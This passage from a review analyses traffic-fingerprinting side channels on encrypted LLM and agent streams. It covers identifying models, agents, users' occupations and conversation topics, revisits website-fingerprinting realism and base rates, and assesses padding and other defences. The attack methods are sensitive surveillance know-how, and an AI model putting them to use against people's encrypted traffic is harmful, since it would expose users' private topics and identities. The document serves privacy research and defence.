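Burst features alone did almost as well as all 168 features, and they were the only family whose removal lowered accuracy. They are also the largest family, which helps them in both comparisons. They include the duration of bursts and the pauses between them, which explains why the classifier could do without the separate timing features. The paper's abstract gives a higher accuracy, 97.7%, which *Detecting Shadow AI* repeats, but this figure doesn't appear in the detailed results.

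The researchers also estimated the leak in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and identifying one of ten models takes 3.32 bits. The mutual information between the traffic X and the model M is

I(X; M) = H(M) − H(M | X)

where H(M) is the uncertainty before seeing the traffic, here the full 3.32 bits, and H(M | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Features that describe the number of bytes in the response's bursts revealed 3.02 bits. The remaining 0.30 bits correspond to a choice among 2^0.30 ≈ 1.2 equally likely models, so the observer is nearly certain. The gaps between packets revealed 1.68 bits, which leaves the equivalent of about three models.

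Fano's inequality converts the remaining uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. With 0.30 bits left, no classifier could be right more than about 97% of the time. A random forest using the same burst features reached 86.9%. Pouryousef and colleagues argue that the leak is a property of the traffic and doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of classifier. That is true of mutual information in general, but their estimate of 3.02 bits is approximate because it treats the features as independent of each other for any given model.

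One of the burst features, the size of the smallest incoming burst, may identify a model by the length of its name. This size hardly varied between responses from the same model, and it had eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suspect a fixed record, such as metadata or a closing message. Many servers put the model's name in such records, and the ten names, as the paper lists them, have exactly eight different lengths. The two models that the classifier confused most often, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B, both have names of 20 characters. This may be a coincidence, since the paper doesn't show the messages themselves. If it isn't, the classifier was partly measuring the length of the name, which a provider could easily disguise.

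### A fingerprint of the whole system

Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint belongs to the whole serving system, not just the model. Two of their models share a 14-billion-parameter base, but one has extra training in scientific reasoning. The classifier still recognised the two models 100% and 96.7% of the time. Extra training changes how a model words and formats its answers, which changes the sizes of the pieces it streams. The tokenizer, server software and hardware also affect the traffic.

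Hardware can change the timing a great deal. When Alhazbi and colleagues moved their 16 small models from a GPU to a CPU, the average gaps grew from 3–10 milliseconds to 20–140. A customer whose traffic no longer matches the expected fingerprint therefore can't tell whether the provider has replaced the model or the machine. Alhazbi and colleagues propose recalibrating after each hardware change, but a customer would have to know about the change. Pouryousef and colleagues ran all their models on one server, so they didn't test whether a model remains recognisable on another.

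Adding instructions before and after each prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. The model names stayed the same, so name length can't fully explain the earlier results. The classifier must also have relied on the form of the responses, which the added instructions changed. Changing the temperature lowered accuracy to between 75.0% and 88.8%.

The researchers present these changes as possible countermeasures, but ordinary users also phrase their requests in many ways. An attacker could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by training on more varied prompts. Lengthening the list of models reduced accuracy less, from 98.5% with five models to 92.2% with 20. With a simpler set of 35 features, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 48.8%. In all these tests, the true model was on the attacker's list.

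### Recognising an agent by its tools

An agent is an LLM system that can plan several steps and use tools, such as a search engine or an image generator. Its traffic has more structure than that of a plain chat. An agent that draws a picture may send a short description, pause, and then transfer a large amount of data. A web search produces one burst of traffic when the agent finds the pages and another when it summarises them.

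Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, use these patterns in an attack called AgentPrint. They tested it on 50 popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can create and share. They wrote 150 prompts for each, partly by asking the GPTs what they could do, and collected 7,311 usable traces.

AgentPrint takes its features from a 2023 website fingerprinting attack that divides a trace into time slots and counts the packets in each direction. AgentPrint uses 1,800 slots and also adds up the bytes in each direction. If the server sends packets of 400, 500 and 100 bytes during one slot and the user sends nothing, the entries for that slot are 3 packets and 1,000 bytes incoming, and 0 packets and 0 bytes outgoing. A convolutional network looks for patterns in the full table of 2 × 2 × 1,800 = 7,200 numbers. The method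 doesn't need the lengths of individual tokens, so it can work even when a service batches and pads them.

The average F1 scores were:

| | Only traffic with the agent's provider | All traffic during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed world | 0.824 | 0.866 |
| Open world | 0.812 | 0.848 |

The right-hand column is higher mainly because some agents send users to characteristic outside websites. The small drop in the open world may not hold in practice, because only 428 traces, about 6% of the total, came from unmonitored agents, whereas the GPT store had more than 755,000 agents in October 2024. The researchers also left out agents without special tools and discarded short text-only conversations, which are the hardest cases to recognise.

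### From agents to occupations

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the agents that people use reveal their occupations. They had no labelled users to learn from, so they used a US government database that lists the work activities of 923 occupations. An LLM judged which activities each agent could help with, and the program calculated how well the agent suited each broad group of occupations, such as managers or medical workers. For a user whose agents, from most to least used, are a₁, a₂ and so on, the score of group c is

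score(c) = Σ α(1 − α)^(i−1) × R(aᵢ, c)

R is positive if the agent suits that group better than other agents tend to. The parameter α sets how quickly the weights fall. With α = 0.5, the user's favourite agent has a weight of 0.5, the next 0.25 and the third 0.125.

The headline results are the shares of users whose true group was among the program's top three guesses: 73.9% for simulated users and 69.1% for real ones. The papers' tables also show how large each group was, which makes it possible to calculate how often someone would be right by always naming the largest groups:

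| | First guess | Always naming the largest group | Top three guesses | Always naming the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users | 41.2% | 21.2% | 73.9% | 51.7% |
| 49 survey participants | 46.3% | 26.5% | 69.1% | 67.3% |

For the real participants, the top-three score is barely better than a fixed answer that ignores their agents. The first guesses are better evidence that a person's choice of agents reveals something about their work. The participants picked agents they would probably use from a list of 55, and the researchers simulated AgentPrint's errors rather than observing the participants' traffic. For the simulated users, an LLM invented the working days and chose the agents, so those results may partly reflect stereotypes that LLMs share. Those results also cover only the occupations most suited to LLM use. For all 923 occupations, the top-three score was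 58.9%.

An agent's browsing traffic can also reveal the role it has been given. In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) had LLM-driven agents browse ten websites as 15 characters, including a bargain hunter and a sceptical fact-checker. From 1,000 consecutive packets, a classifier recognised the character about 84% of the time. It wrongly assigned about a third of the samples from unfamiliar characters to one of the 15. The traffic came from websites, not streamed LLM responses. The study also doesn't establish that real people with these habits are equally recognisable, as an agent following one fixed description may behave much more consistently than a person.

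### What is a team of agents working on?

Some systems divide a job among several agents. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. All the agents used the same small Llama model, so the classifier could not rely on differences between models. The observer saw the agents' traffic with the model but not their messages to each other.

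The agents communicated in one of two layouts. In the "graph" layout, every agent could contact every other, and in the "star" layout, a central planner coordinated them. On tasks it had not seen in training, a random forest recognised the kind of task with the following accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing:

| What the classifier used | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All 247 features | 85.3% | 86.0% |
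| No packet sizes or amounts of data | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Traffic from one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Traffic from up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |

The second row shows that the order and timing of the work reveal something even without sizes. But the most useful single feature in both layouts was the amount of data in the larger outgoing bursts, which contain the agents' prompts. Several kinds of task came from separate public datasets, so the classifier may have learned each dataset's typical prompt lengths as well as the nature of the work.

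When Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on one layout and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. An attacker would therefore need to know how the team communicates, or collect examples of each layout. The size of the experiment is uncertain because the paper gives two counts of these team runs, 2,838 and 3,970. The best accuracy given in the abstract for this task, 90.7%, doesn't appear in the detailed results.

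## Would the attacks work outside the laboratory?

Researchers have argued since at least 2014 over whether website fingerprinting would work outside the laboratory, and much of what they learned applies to LLM traffic. In a typical laboratory test, the attacker knows when each page load begins, uses the same browser and connection as the victim, and records the training data at about the same time as the victim's traffic. A real attacker lacks some of these advantages.

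### Small changes that ruined the website attacks

Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, removed these advantages one at a time. They repeatedly recorded the home pages of 100 popular sites over Tor, trained classifiers from earlier papers on one set of recordings, and tested them on another set that differed in a single respect. The classifier they relied on most had the following accuracy:

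| Difference between training and test | Same conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A second tab, opened half a second later | 77.1% | 9.8% |
| Tor Browser 3.5, then the older 2.4.7 | 76.4% | 16.3% |
| Tor Browser 3.5, then 3.5.2.1 | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Recorded in Leuven, then in New York | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| Recorded in Singapore, then in New York | 76.4% | 68.5% |

In the test with two tabs, the classifier only had to identify one of the two pages, and it still failed nine times out of ten. Accuracy held up when the attack moved between Singapore and New York, but not when the move involved Leuven. Juarez and colleagues suspect this is because the machines in Singapore and New York were in data centres of the same company, while the one in Leuven was on a university network.

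A classifier trained once and tested on later recordings also fell below 50% accuracy in less than ten days. Changes to a page can cause this. For example, between 14 and 16 February, traces of Google's German home page fell into two separate groups by size because the page carried a special Valentine's Day drawing on some visits.

People also browse differently from test scripts. Juarez and colleagues took 100 addresses from each of three people's browsing records and tested a classifier trained on popular home pages. On sites it was trained on, the classifier was right 15%, 16% and 1% of the time for the three people. One likely reason is that more than half of the addresses in the complete records were inner pages, such as search results, whose traffic differs from that of the same site's home page.

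An attacker can recover part of these losses by training on more realistic traffic. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015) tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on a mixture of single-tab and two-tab traffic. The classifier found 14% of pages when trained only on single tabs and 68% when its training data included two-tab recordings. ARES, an attack designed for overlapping pages, reached a precision of 0.904 with two tabs and 0.869 with five in its developers' own closed-world tests, reported in *Towards Robust Multi-tab Website Fingerprinting* (2025). *Beyond a Single Perspective* measured a precision of only 0.64 for ARES on a mixture of sessions with two to five tabs, though that was still well ahead of the other attacks.

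### When the target is rare

A classifier can keep its laboratory accuracy and still be useless if people seldom visit the pages it looks for. With recall R, false-positive rate F, and r other visits for every visit to a monitored page,

precision = R / (R + r × F)

Juarez and colleagues monitored the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter against a background of almost 35,000 others. Recall was about 80%, and the false-positive rate settled at 2.6%. With these two rates, precision depends on how often people visit the monitored pages:

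| Visits to the monitored pages | Other visits per target visit (r) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% of all visits, as for the four home pages | 27 | 53% |
| 0.5%, as for four less popular pages | 199 | 13% |
| 4 in 30,000, if people visited all pages equally often | 7,500 | 0.4% |

The first two shares come from the records of 80 people whom other researchers had paid to work on monitored computers. The 2014 paper prints the middle result as 0.13%, but the formula gives 0.13, which is 13%. Even at 13%, nearly nine out of ten flags would be wrong, and a page that interests a censor may be rarer still.

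Juarez and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by rejecting the classifier's low-confidence guesses. This cut them from 647 to 235 without lowering recall, but they did not consider the problem solved, because some false alarms came with high confidence. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) mentions two other responses. Tao Wang proposed optimising attacks for precision and including the base rate in the measure. Pulls and Dahlberg proposed a "website oracle", a separate source, such as records of address lookups, that shows whether anyone visited the site at a given moment. The attacker can then discard every alarm raised when nobody was visiting, which helps most with rarely visited sites.

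### Tests on real Tor traffic

Cherubin and colleagues also ran the first evaluation that used real Tor users' traffic as ground truth. Whoever runs the last relay on a Tor route, called the exit, can see which domains people visit but not who they are. An attacker can therefore run an exit to collect labelled examples of real browsing, train a classifier on them, and use it on traffic recorded near a victim. The researchers ran an exit for a week in July 2020 and observed 3.9 million traces from 671,149 websites, whose names they replaced with pseudonyms.

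Accuracy was above 95% with five popular sites monitored, but below 80% with 25 and below 60% with 100. It also varied greatly between sites. Of the 95 popular sites that appeared during the week, the classifier missed fewer than a quarter of the visits to 45 of them, but more than 90% of the visits to six others. With a list that included less popular sites, the average precision (a measure close to AUPRC) barely reached 0.1.

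In a second experiment, Cherubin and colleagues measured how well a classifier could pick out visits to five monitored sites among real traffic. Its average precision was 0.03 when it was trained on recordings from an automated browser, as in nearly all earlier studies, and 0.52 when it was trained on real traffic. The 0.52 was for the most favourable of ten sets of five sites. The researchers concluded that an attacker could succeed with a handful of well-chosen sites but not with general surveillance.

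Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, collected data that help explain the gap. They ran eight exit relays for 13 weeks in 2023 and recorded 13.9 million connections to 1.14 million domains, which form the GTT23 dataset. Half of the connections carried at most 25 cells, enough for about 10.5 kilobytes of content, whereas more than 90% of web pages exceed 450 kilobytes. Most connections therefore did not carry a full page, and many may have failed or ended early. About 80% of the domains appeared only once. The 28 earlier datasets they surveyed consist of web pages, mostly popular ones, and nearly all were collected with automated browsers.

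Shadbeh and colleagues argue that Cherubin's attacker was needlessly handicapped. At an exit relay the attacker sees only the domain, so all pages of a site end up in one class, even though their traffic may look very different. An attacker who wants to recognise one page can record that page instead. Shadbeh and colleagues did this for their target pages and took only the background traffic from real users, at a guard relay. Their attack reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922, which makes it the strongest evidence for the danger to Tor users. Precision rose to 0.980 and recall to 0.968 when the training data included recordings from the same networks as the test data.

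These results depend on having only ten background traces for every target. A precision of 0.956 at that ratio implies a false-positive rate of about 0.42%. With 1,000 background traces per target, the same classifier's precision would be 0.18, and with 10,000, about 0.02. An automated browser produced all the target visits in both training and testing, so recall for real visitors is uncertain. The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. An attacker who has reason to expect visits to a particular page has a realistic chance of detecting them, but one who searches everybody's traffic for a rare page would mostly find false alarms.

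### Keeping a classifier up to date

The usual remedy for ageing data is to retrain the classifier. Cherubin and colleagues updated theirs with each new trace, and its accuracy remained stable for the week they tested it. *SCSM* first learns general traffic patterns from unlabelled recordings, so it needs only a few labelled ones per site for each update. With ten new labelled traces per site every week, the correct site was among its top three guesses for 77.0% to 81.8% of visits in weeks 8 to 13 of GTT23. Without updates, accuracy generally declined. Shadbeh and colleagues also found that every attack they compared did worse on traffic recorded two and six months later, though some declined much less than others.

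Retraining helps little when the attacker doesn't know what has changed. Yu and colleagues propose a method for when users switch to an unfamiliar proxy protocol. The attacker records each protocol in advance, learns which packets it adds, and removes these from the victim's trace before classifying it. This raised the average F1 score by 0.12, or 27%, which implies a rise from about 0.44 to 0.56. The score exceeded 0.96 under the best conditions, but the classifiers still performed poorly on average.

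Many published scores don't account for classifiers becoming less accurate as traffic changes. *SEROA* (2026), a study of classifiers that adapt to changing traffic, cites recent evaluations in which randomly dividing recordings into training and test sets greatly overstated performance on later traffic. McDonald and Bar Or divided their LLM recordings at random, so they did not test on traffic from a later period than the training data.

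### What lies behind "100% precision"?

McDonald and Bar Or make the boldest claim about using an LLM attack in practice. They projected their results to traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% at recalls of 5%, 10% and 20%, which means an observer would find up to a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of the models, the projected precision was still 100% at a recall of 50%.

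Their test contained far fewer than 10,000 background conversations per target, so they had to measure the false-positive rate and scale it up. They don't report how many false alarms they counted, but their table contains enough information to work it out. Four models have a precision of exactly 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among 2,343 background conversations gives that result:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) = 10.5%

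The researchers held out a fifth of the target questions, and 2,343 is a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions. One false alarm at 10% recall would give 2.3%, which also appears four times in the table, and three false alarms at 50% recall would give 3.8%, which appears once. So the test very probably included about 2,343 Quora questions.

A projected precision of 100% therefore means that the classifier made no mistakes on about 2,343 background conversations. One mistake would have reduced it to 10.5% at 50% recall, or to 4.5% at 20% recall. A sample of this size can't show whether the true rate is low enough for a search among 10,000. The highest rate F that is compatible with no mistakes, at 95% confidence, follows from

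(1 − F)^2,343 = 0.05

which gives F = 0.13%. At that rate, 10,000 background conversations would produce about 13 false alarms. The table shows the resulting precision for different base rates, first for the 17 models with no mistakes at 20% recall, then for the eight with none at 50%:

| Other conversations per target | Lowest compatible precision, 20% recall | Lowest compatible precision, 50% recall |
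|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 98% |
| 100 | 61% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 3.8% |

These are lower limits, and the true precision may be much higher. The paper doesn't explain how it combined the five trials behind each figure. If none of them had a false alarm and each used a fresh sample of background questions, they would have covered about 7,900 different questions, and the limit of 1.5% would rise to about 5%. Establishing a precision of even 50% at 20% recall would have required about 150,000 background conversations with no false alarms. The researchers' largest collection, for GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, had about 109,000 in total, and they needed most of those for training.

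The recall in the projection is also uncertain, because each trial tested only 20 wordings of the target question. An attacker would have to choose a threshold before knowing which one gives 20% recall with no false alarms.

McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively, because it extrapolates from a test set and results on real traffic would depend on what people talk about and how the traffic differs from the recordings. They still think the consistency across models suggests a genuine risk. That is a reasonable claim about the leak, since the classifiers scored nearly perfectly on many services. But all the models received questions from the same pool, so if people ask about subjects it barely covers, such as other financial crimes, the false-positive rate could be higher for all the models at once.

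The top row of the table is more worrying for individuals. An investigator who already suspects someone, and expects one in eleven of that person's conversations to be about the target topic, could trust most of the flags even at the pessimistic rate.

### What a patient observer could gain

McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. A real attacker could design better classifiers and collect more training data, which improved all three they tested. Longer conversations would provide more traffic to analyse, and an attacker could wait for several suspicious conversations from the same user.

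An observer can make far fewer false accusations by waiting for several flags on the same user. Suppose the classifier finds 20% of target conversations and wrongly flags 0.13% of the others, and the observer records 100 conversations from each user. One user in 1,000 has 20 conversations about the target, and the rest have none. Only about 3% of the individual flags would be correct. But if the observer reports only users with three or more flags, each user who discusses the target has an 81% chance of being reported, compared with about 0.03% for everyone else. About 70% of the reported users would have discussed the target.

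This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which is optimistic for the attacker. A law student who often asks about fraud might trigger the same false alarm repeatedly and look more suspicious each time. Repetition also doesn't help expose someone who asks about the subject only once.

Website attackers can use repetition in a similar way. *Stop, Don't Click Here Anymore* (2024) points out that people often open several pages of a site in succession, and that attacks that classify each page separately lose useful information.

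### Which real conditions have the LLM studies covered?

McDonald and Bar Or also expect some real conditions to make the attack harder, namely more varied traffic and network noise. LLM researchers have examined several such conditions, though usually one at a time and on different tasks:

| Condition | Tests so far | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Longer conversations | Carlini and Nasr found that accuracy rose with each exchange | They had only two broad subjects; McDonald and Bar Or and Pouryousef and colleagues used single prompts |
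| Related topics as background | Wei and colleagues told apart questions about the symptoms of 50 diseases | The classifier had trained on all 50; Whisper Leak's background was general questions |
| Changes to the model or service | Carlini and Nasr repeated an attack for a month, and on GPT-3.5 it suddenly fell to chance | How often an attacker would have to retrain a topic classifier |
| Network noise | Alhazbi and colleagues' classifier did worse in another country and through a virtual private network | They identified models, not topics |
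| Mixed traffic | Zhang and colleagues included the outside websites that an agent's user visits | Several conversations at once; Pouryousef and colleagues assume correctly separated interactions |

Rewording lowered accuracy in several studies, and so did changing how a team of agents communicates. The drops in accuracy were large but seldom total, much as they were for the website attacks.

Some of the obstacles are probably smaller for chatbots than for websites over Tor. A chatbot's traffic usually goes to a recognisable server, so an observer can separate it from a video or a software update more easily than it can separate two pages in one Tor connection. The observer loses this advantage if the user sends everything through a virtual private network.

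Changes to a provider's message format may be a larger obstacle, because they can make all of an attacker's recordings of that service outdated at once, whereas a website owner changes only one site at a time. Four providers changed their streams between August and October 2025, after the main recordings for Whisper Leak were made, so the projection describes those services as they were before the changes.

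Where the traffic is recorded may also matter. McDonald and Bar Or used cloud-hosted machines, and Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server. Neither study tested whether a classifier trained on such recordings works on a phone with a weak Wi-Fi signal. In 2014, a classifier trained on traffic recorded in Leuven failed on traffic recorded in New York. That is a reason for caution, although the classifier was much older and the traffic was of a different kind. Packet sizes should change less than timing from one location to another.

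### Has anyone used these attacks on real people?

McDonald and Bar Or warn that governments or internet providers could identify people who discuss political dissent, health or legal problems, but they report no case of it. Cherubin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no public study had conclusively shown that website fingerprinting could succeed against Tor in the real world. They ran their own classifier on real users' traffic only at the exit, where the users are anonymous.

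The gateway described in the leaked Geedge documents comes closest to a deployed system, but it looks for censorship-evasion software rather than the subject of a conversation.

A lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried these attacks. Neither the user nor the chatbot's provider would notice someone recording the traffic, and an agency that used such a classifier would have little reason to publish its results.

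## Do the web and voice defences protect LLM streams?

Traffic classifiers depend on differences in traffic that the sender could often remove. A server or browser can pad its packets, add fake ones or delay real ones. Padding and fake packets use extra bandwidth, and delays make the user wait. Researchers studied these trade-offs for web pages and calls long before chatbots became popular, and the defences that LLM providers have adopted since 2024 resemble the older ones.

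### Padding web packets one by one

The obvious defence against a classifier that counts packet lengths is to make all packets the same length. When Liberatore and Levine padded every packet to the largest size the network carries, usually 1,500 bytes, the accuracy of their naive Bayes attack fell from 68% to about 7%. Dyer, Coull and colleagues showed in *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (2012) that a different attack would have been much more accurate against this padding.

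They simulated nine defences on the recordings that Herrmann and colleagues had made in 2009, and trained each classifier on the defended traffic, as a real attacker would. These are the results for seven of the defences with 128 websites, where random guessing is right 0.8% of the time:

| Defence | Extra bandwidth | Accuracy of the 2009 attack | Accuracy of the 2011 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
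| Round each packet up to a multiple of 128 bytes | 3.4% | 89.4% | 96.8% |
| Round each packet up to a power of two | 10.3% | 72.0% | 96.6% |
| Add a new random amount to each packet | 7.1% | 40.1% | 94.9% |
| Add the same random amount to all packets of a visit | 7.1% | 13.1% | 90.6% |
| Pad every packet to the maximum | 58.1% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Traffic morphing | 49.8% | 6.3% | 88.7% |
| Direct target sampling | 66.5% | 2.7% | 81.8% |

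Traffic morphing and direct target sampling pad and split packets to match the packet sizes typical of another website. Both work well against the 2009 attack, which counts packet lengths. The 2011 attack, by Panchenko and colleagues, also uses bursts and totals, and none of the nine defences brought its accuracy below 80%.

Padding individual packets does little to hide how many there are. If one page takes 100 packets and another takes 160, averaging 1,000 bytes each, the pages differ by 60,000 bytes. Padding every packet to 1,500 bytes increases the difference to 90,000. A classifier that used only the total bytes in each direction still recognised 62.7% of visits when every packet had the maximum size. Dyer and colleagues then combined three coarse features (total time, total bytes and burst size) and again achieved at least 80% accuracy against every defence.

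Random padding worked better when all packets of a visit received the same amount. If the amount changes with every packet, the high and low values average out, so the total grows by nearly the same number of bytes on each visit. The random padding in LLM streams has this weakness too.

The tests were closed-world and used clean recordings, so the defences might do better against a real attacker. But a provider can't rely on real conditions to hinder the attacker, and most of these defences reduced attack success by only a few percentage points.

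### Sending at a constant rate

Dyer and colleagues also tested a deliberately wasteful defence called BuFLO. It sends packets of one size at fixed intervals, fills them with dummy data when there is nothing to send, and continues for at least a set time. An observer then learns nothing from individual packets but can still learn something from the length of the transmission.

At 1,000 bytes every 40 milliseconds, for example, BuFLO carries 25,000 bytes per second, so a page of 250,000 bytes takes 10 seconds and a page of 500,000 takes 20. With no minimum time, every difference in size becomes a difference in duration, and a classifier that used only total time improved from 9.9% to 27.3%. With a minimum of 10 seconds, all pages up to 250,000 bytes look the same, and only larger ones can be distinguished by their duration.

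Stronger settings cost more, as the results for 128 websites show:

| Packets | Minimum time | Extra bandwidth | Delay | Accuracy of the 2011 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bytes every 40 ms | None | 94% | 6.0 s | 27.3% |
| 1,000 bytes every 40 ms | 10 s | 129% | 6.0 s | 14.1% |
| 1,500 bytes every 40 ms | 10 s | 198% | 3.6 s | 9.4% |
| 1,500 bytes every 20 ms | 10 s | 419% | 1.2 s | 5.1% |

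The simulation assumed perfect timing, which real software can't maintain. Even so, in the setting that added the most traffic, an attacker was right about six times as often as by guessing. Few people would accept a fivefold increase in traffic for that level of protection.

### What a provable bound promises

Testing a defence against known classifiers can't rule out a better classifier that would defeat it. Some defences therefore come with a mathematical limit on how well any classifier can do.

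Tamaraw, a successor to BuFLO, also sends fixed-size packets at fixed intervals, but it continues until the number of packets reaches a multiple of some chosen number. Pages of similar size therefore end up with identical traffic. Suppose 100 equally popular pages fall into eight groups in this way. Within a group, the attacker can do no better than to name one page every time, so at most eight of the 100 pages get the right label. The bound is

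accuracy ≤ number of groups / number of pages

or 8% here. Larger groups lower the limit but need more padding. The limit is also only an average, and a page that is alone in its group has no protection at all.

Liu and colleagues list Tamaraw among the defences that attackers later broke by using timing. If packets are sent at perfectly regular intervals, the only timing information left is the total duration, which the bound already includes. An attack can therefore exceed the bound only if the real traffic departs from those intervals, for instance because a busy computer sends some packets late.

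NetShaper offers a guarantee based on differential privacy. McDonald and Bar Or describe it as a system on the network path that reshapes both the sizes and the timing of packets at regular intervals. For two streams A and B that the guarantee covers, and any set T of traffic patterns an observer might record, differential privacy requires

P(T | A) ≤ e^ε × P(T | B) + δ

The parameter ε limits how much more likely a pattern may be under one stream than under the other, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero and both streams are equally likely beforehand, the observer's best guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 95% for ε = 3.

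The same inequality limits how well an observer can identify conversations on a rare topic. If there are 10,000 other conversations for every target and ε is 1, no recording of a single protected response can raise the odds that a conversation is a target above 2.7 to 10,000. Repeated observation weakens this limit, because ten protected responses on the same topic, each with ε = 1, have a combined ε of up to 10, which would allow odds of about 2 to 1. A claim of differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε and the amount of traffic it covers.

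### Dummy packets and the networks that beat them

Sending packets at a constant rate delays real packets when a page is busy and wastes bandwidth when it is idle. WTF-PAD, proposed in *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense*, avoids the delay by sending real packets immediately. It puts dummy packets into unusually long gaps, which makes the pauses between bursts harder to recognise.

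The 2018 *Deep Fingerprinting* network broke this defence, according to Liu and colleagues, probably because the dummy packets change from visit to visit while the page's own packets keep roughly the same order. With hundreds of defended recordings of each site, a network can learn which patterns persist. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2023 review in which Mathews and colleagues tested nine website defences against deep-learning attacks and found that most gave less protection than their designers had claimed.

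Liu and colleagues measured how FRONT, another defence that injects dummy packets, affects the information in Tor traffic. It reduced the information in packet directions by 63%, from 0.637 bits to about 0.24, but hardly changed timing, which still added 0.021 bits to what the directions revealed. That is a very small amount on a crude measure, but it fits the general pattern that a defence aimed at one kind of feature leaves others for the attacker to use.

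Low-overhead defences with excellent results continue to appear. Liu and colleagues mention one that stopped seven attacks 97% of the time with less than 2% extra bandwidth. After WTF-PAD, such a result needs testing against a classifier designed specifically to beat the defence.

### Why padding works better for calls

For the phrase-spotting attack of 2008, Wright and colleagues padded encrypted speech so that every packet was a multiple of 128, 256 or 512 bits. Here is the effect on three typical packet sizes, in bytes:

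| Original size | Multiple of 128 bits | Multiple of 256 bits | Multiple of 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 48 | 64 | 64 |
| 62 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 86 | 96 | 96 | 128 |

Padding to multiples of 128 bits keeps all three sizes different, though many neighbouring sizes merge. Padding to multiples of 256 bits makes the two smaller packets the same size. Recall fell from 50% without padding to 15% with 128 bits and 4% with 256 bits, and precision fell from 51% to 16% and 4%. The researchers padded the training data in the same way, so these drops were not merely due to unfamiliar packet sizes.

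Padding increased bandwidth by 8.8% for 128 bits, 16.5% for 256 and 30.8% for 512. Wright and colleagues used continuous speech. Real calls would need somewhat more bandwidth because they also contain silence, which is encoded in small packets that padding enlarges proportionally more.

Padding that increased traffic by 16.5% nearly stopped the attack on calls, while padding that increased it by 58% hardly affected the best attack on web pages. Padding works better on calls because a call sends a packet every 20 milliseconds whatever the caller says. The number of packets therefore reveals only how long the call lasts, and their timing reveals almost nothing, so nearly all the leaked information is in the packet sizes. A constant-bit-rate codec also removes this leak, but it uses more bandwidth than a variable-bit-rate codec.

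A streamed LLM response is sent in small packets, like a voice call, but its text determines the number of packets, as a web page's content does. Packet timing may also depend on the text.

### Random padding in LLM streams

Weiss and colleagues recommended random padding when they published their token-length attack. Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies' applications, adopted it in March 2024, adding a field with text of random length to every message that carries a token. OpenAI and Microsoft added a similar field, called "obfuscation", in 2025.

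McDonald and Bar Or tested Microsoft's version on GPT-4o mini by collecting traffic with and without it in parallel. With it, the AUPRC of their LightGBM classifier for detecting conversations about money laundering fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. They attribute the remaining leakage to timing and the cumulative size of the response.

Microsoft says in a blog post that the fix reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. The evidence for this is weak. An AUPRC of 92.9% is higher than the best scores for undefended Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini models, which the same researchers present as vulnerable. In their main experiment, LightGBM scored only 91.3% on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini without padding, so the score differed more between the two data collections than it changed with padding.

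Microsoft could still be right about mass surveillance. For GPT-4o mini on its service without padding, the best attack had an AUPRC of 93.4%, but its projected precision at 10% recall was 2.3%, assuming 10,000 other conversations for every target. A single false alarm in the test is enough to produce a figure that low, so it isn't strong evidence that Microsoft is right. McDonald and Bar Or don't give a projection for padded traffic. Someone who already suspects a particular user needs far less precision, so a score of 92.9% isn't reassuring in that case.

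### What shows through the padding

A small example shows why padding each token is not enough. Take "I have an itchy rash." again, with a server that uses speculative decoding and sends the tokens in groups of three, one and two. Each message has 100 bytes of wrapper and encryption. To hide the lengths of words, the server now pads every token to 20 bytes:

| Arrival | Tokens | Size without padding | Size with padding |
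|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | I / have / an | 109 | 160 |
| 40 ms | itchy | 106 | 120 |
| 80 ms | rash / . | 106 | 140 |

An observer can no longer work out the number of letters, but can still find the exact number of tokens in each message. Subtracting 100 from each padded size and dividing by 20 gives 3, 1 and 2. Padding has made the token counts easier to work out in this case, because without it the last two messages were the same size even though one contained twice as many tokens.

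Sending each token in its own padded message would not help much. The observer would see six 120-byte messages, three arriving together, then one, then two, and could still tell the total number of tokens and the speed of the response.

Wei and colleagues padded every token to the maximum token length, and their classifier still identified more than half of their 50 medical questions from the number of tokens per message. Zhang and colleagues found in *NETECHO* that padding left their topic classifier with only group sizes to work from. Group sizes were revealing on DeepSeek's services and vLLM but useless on GPT-4o. Padding can therefore be nearly sufficient on one service and weak on another, depending on how the provider generates and groups tokens.

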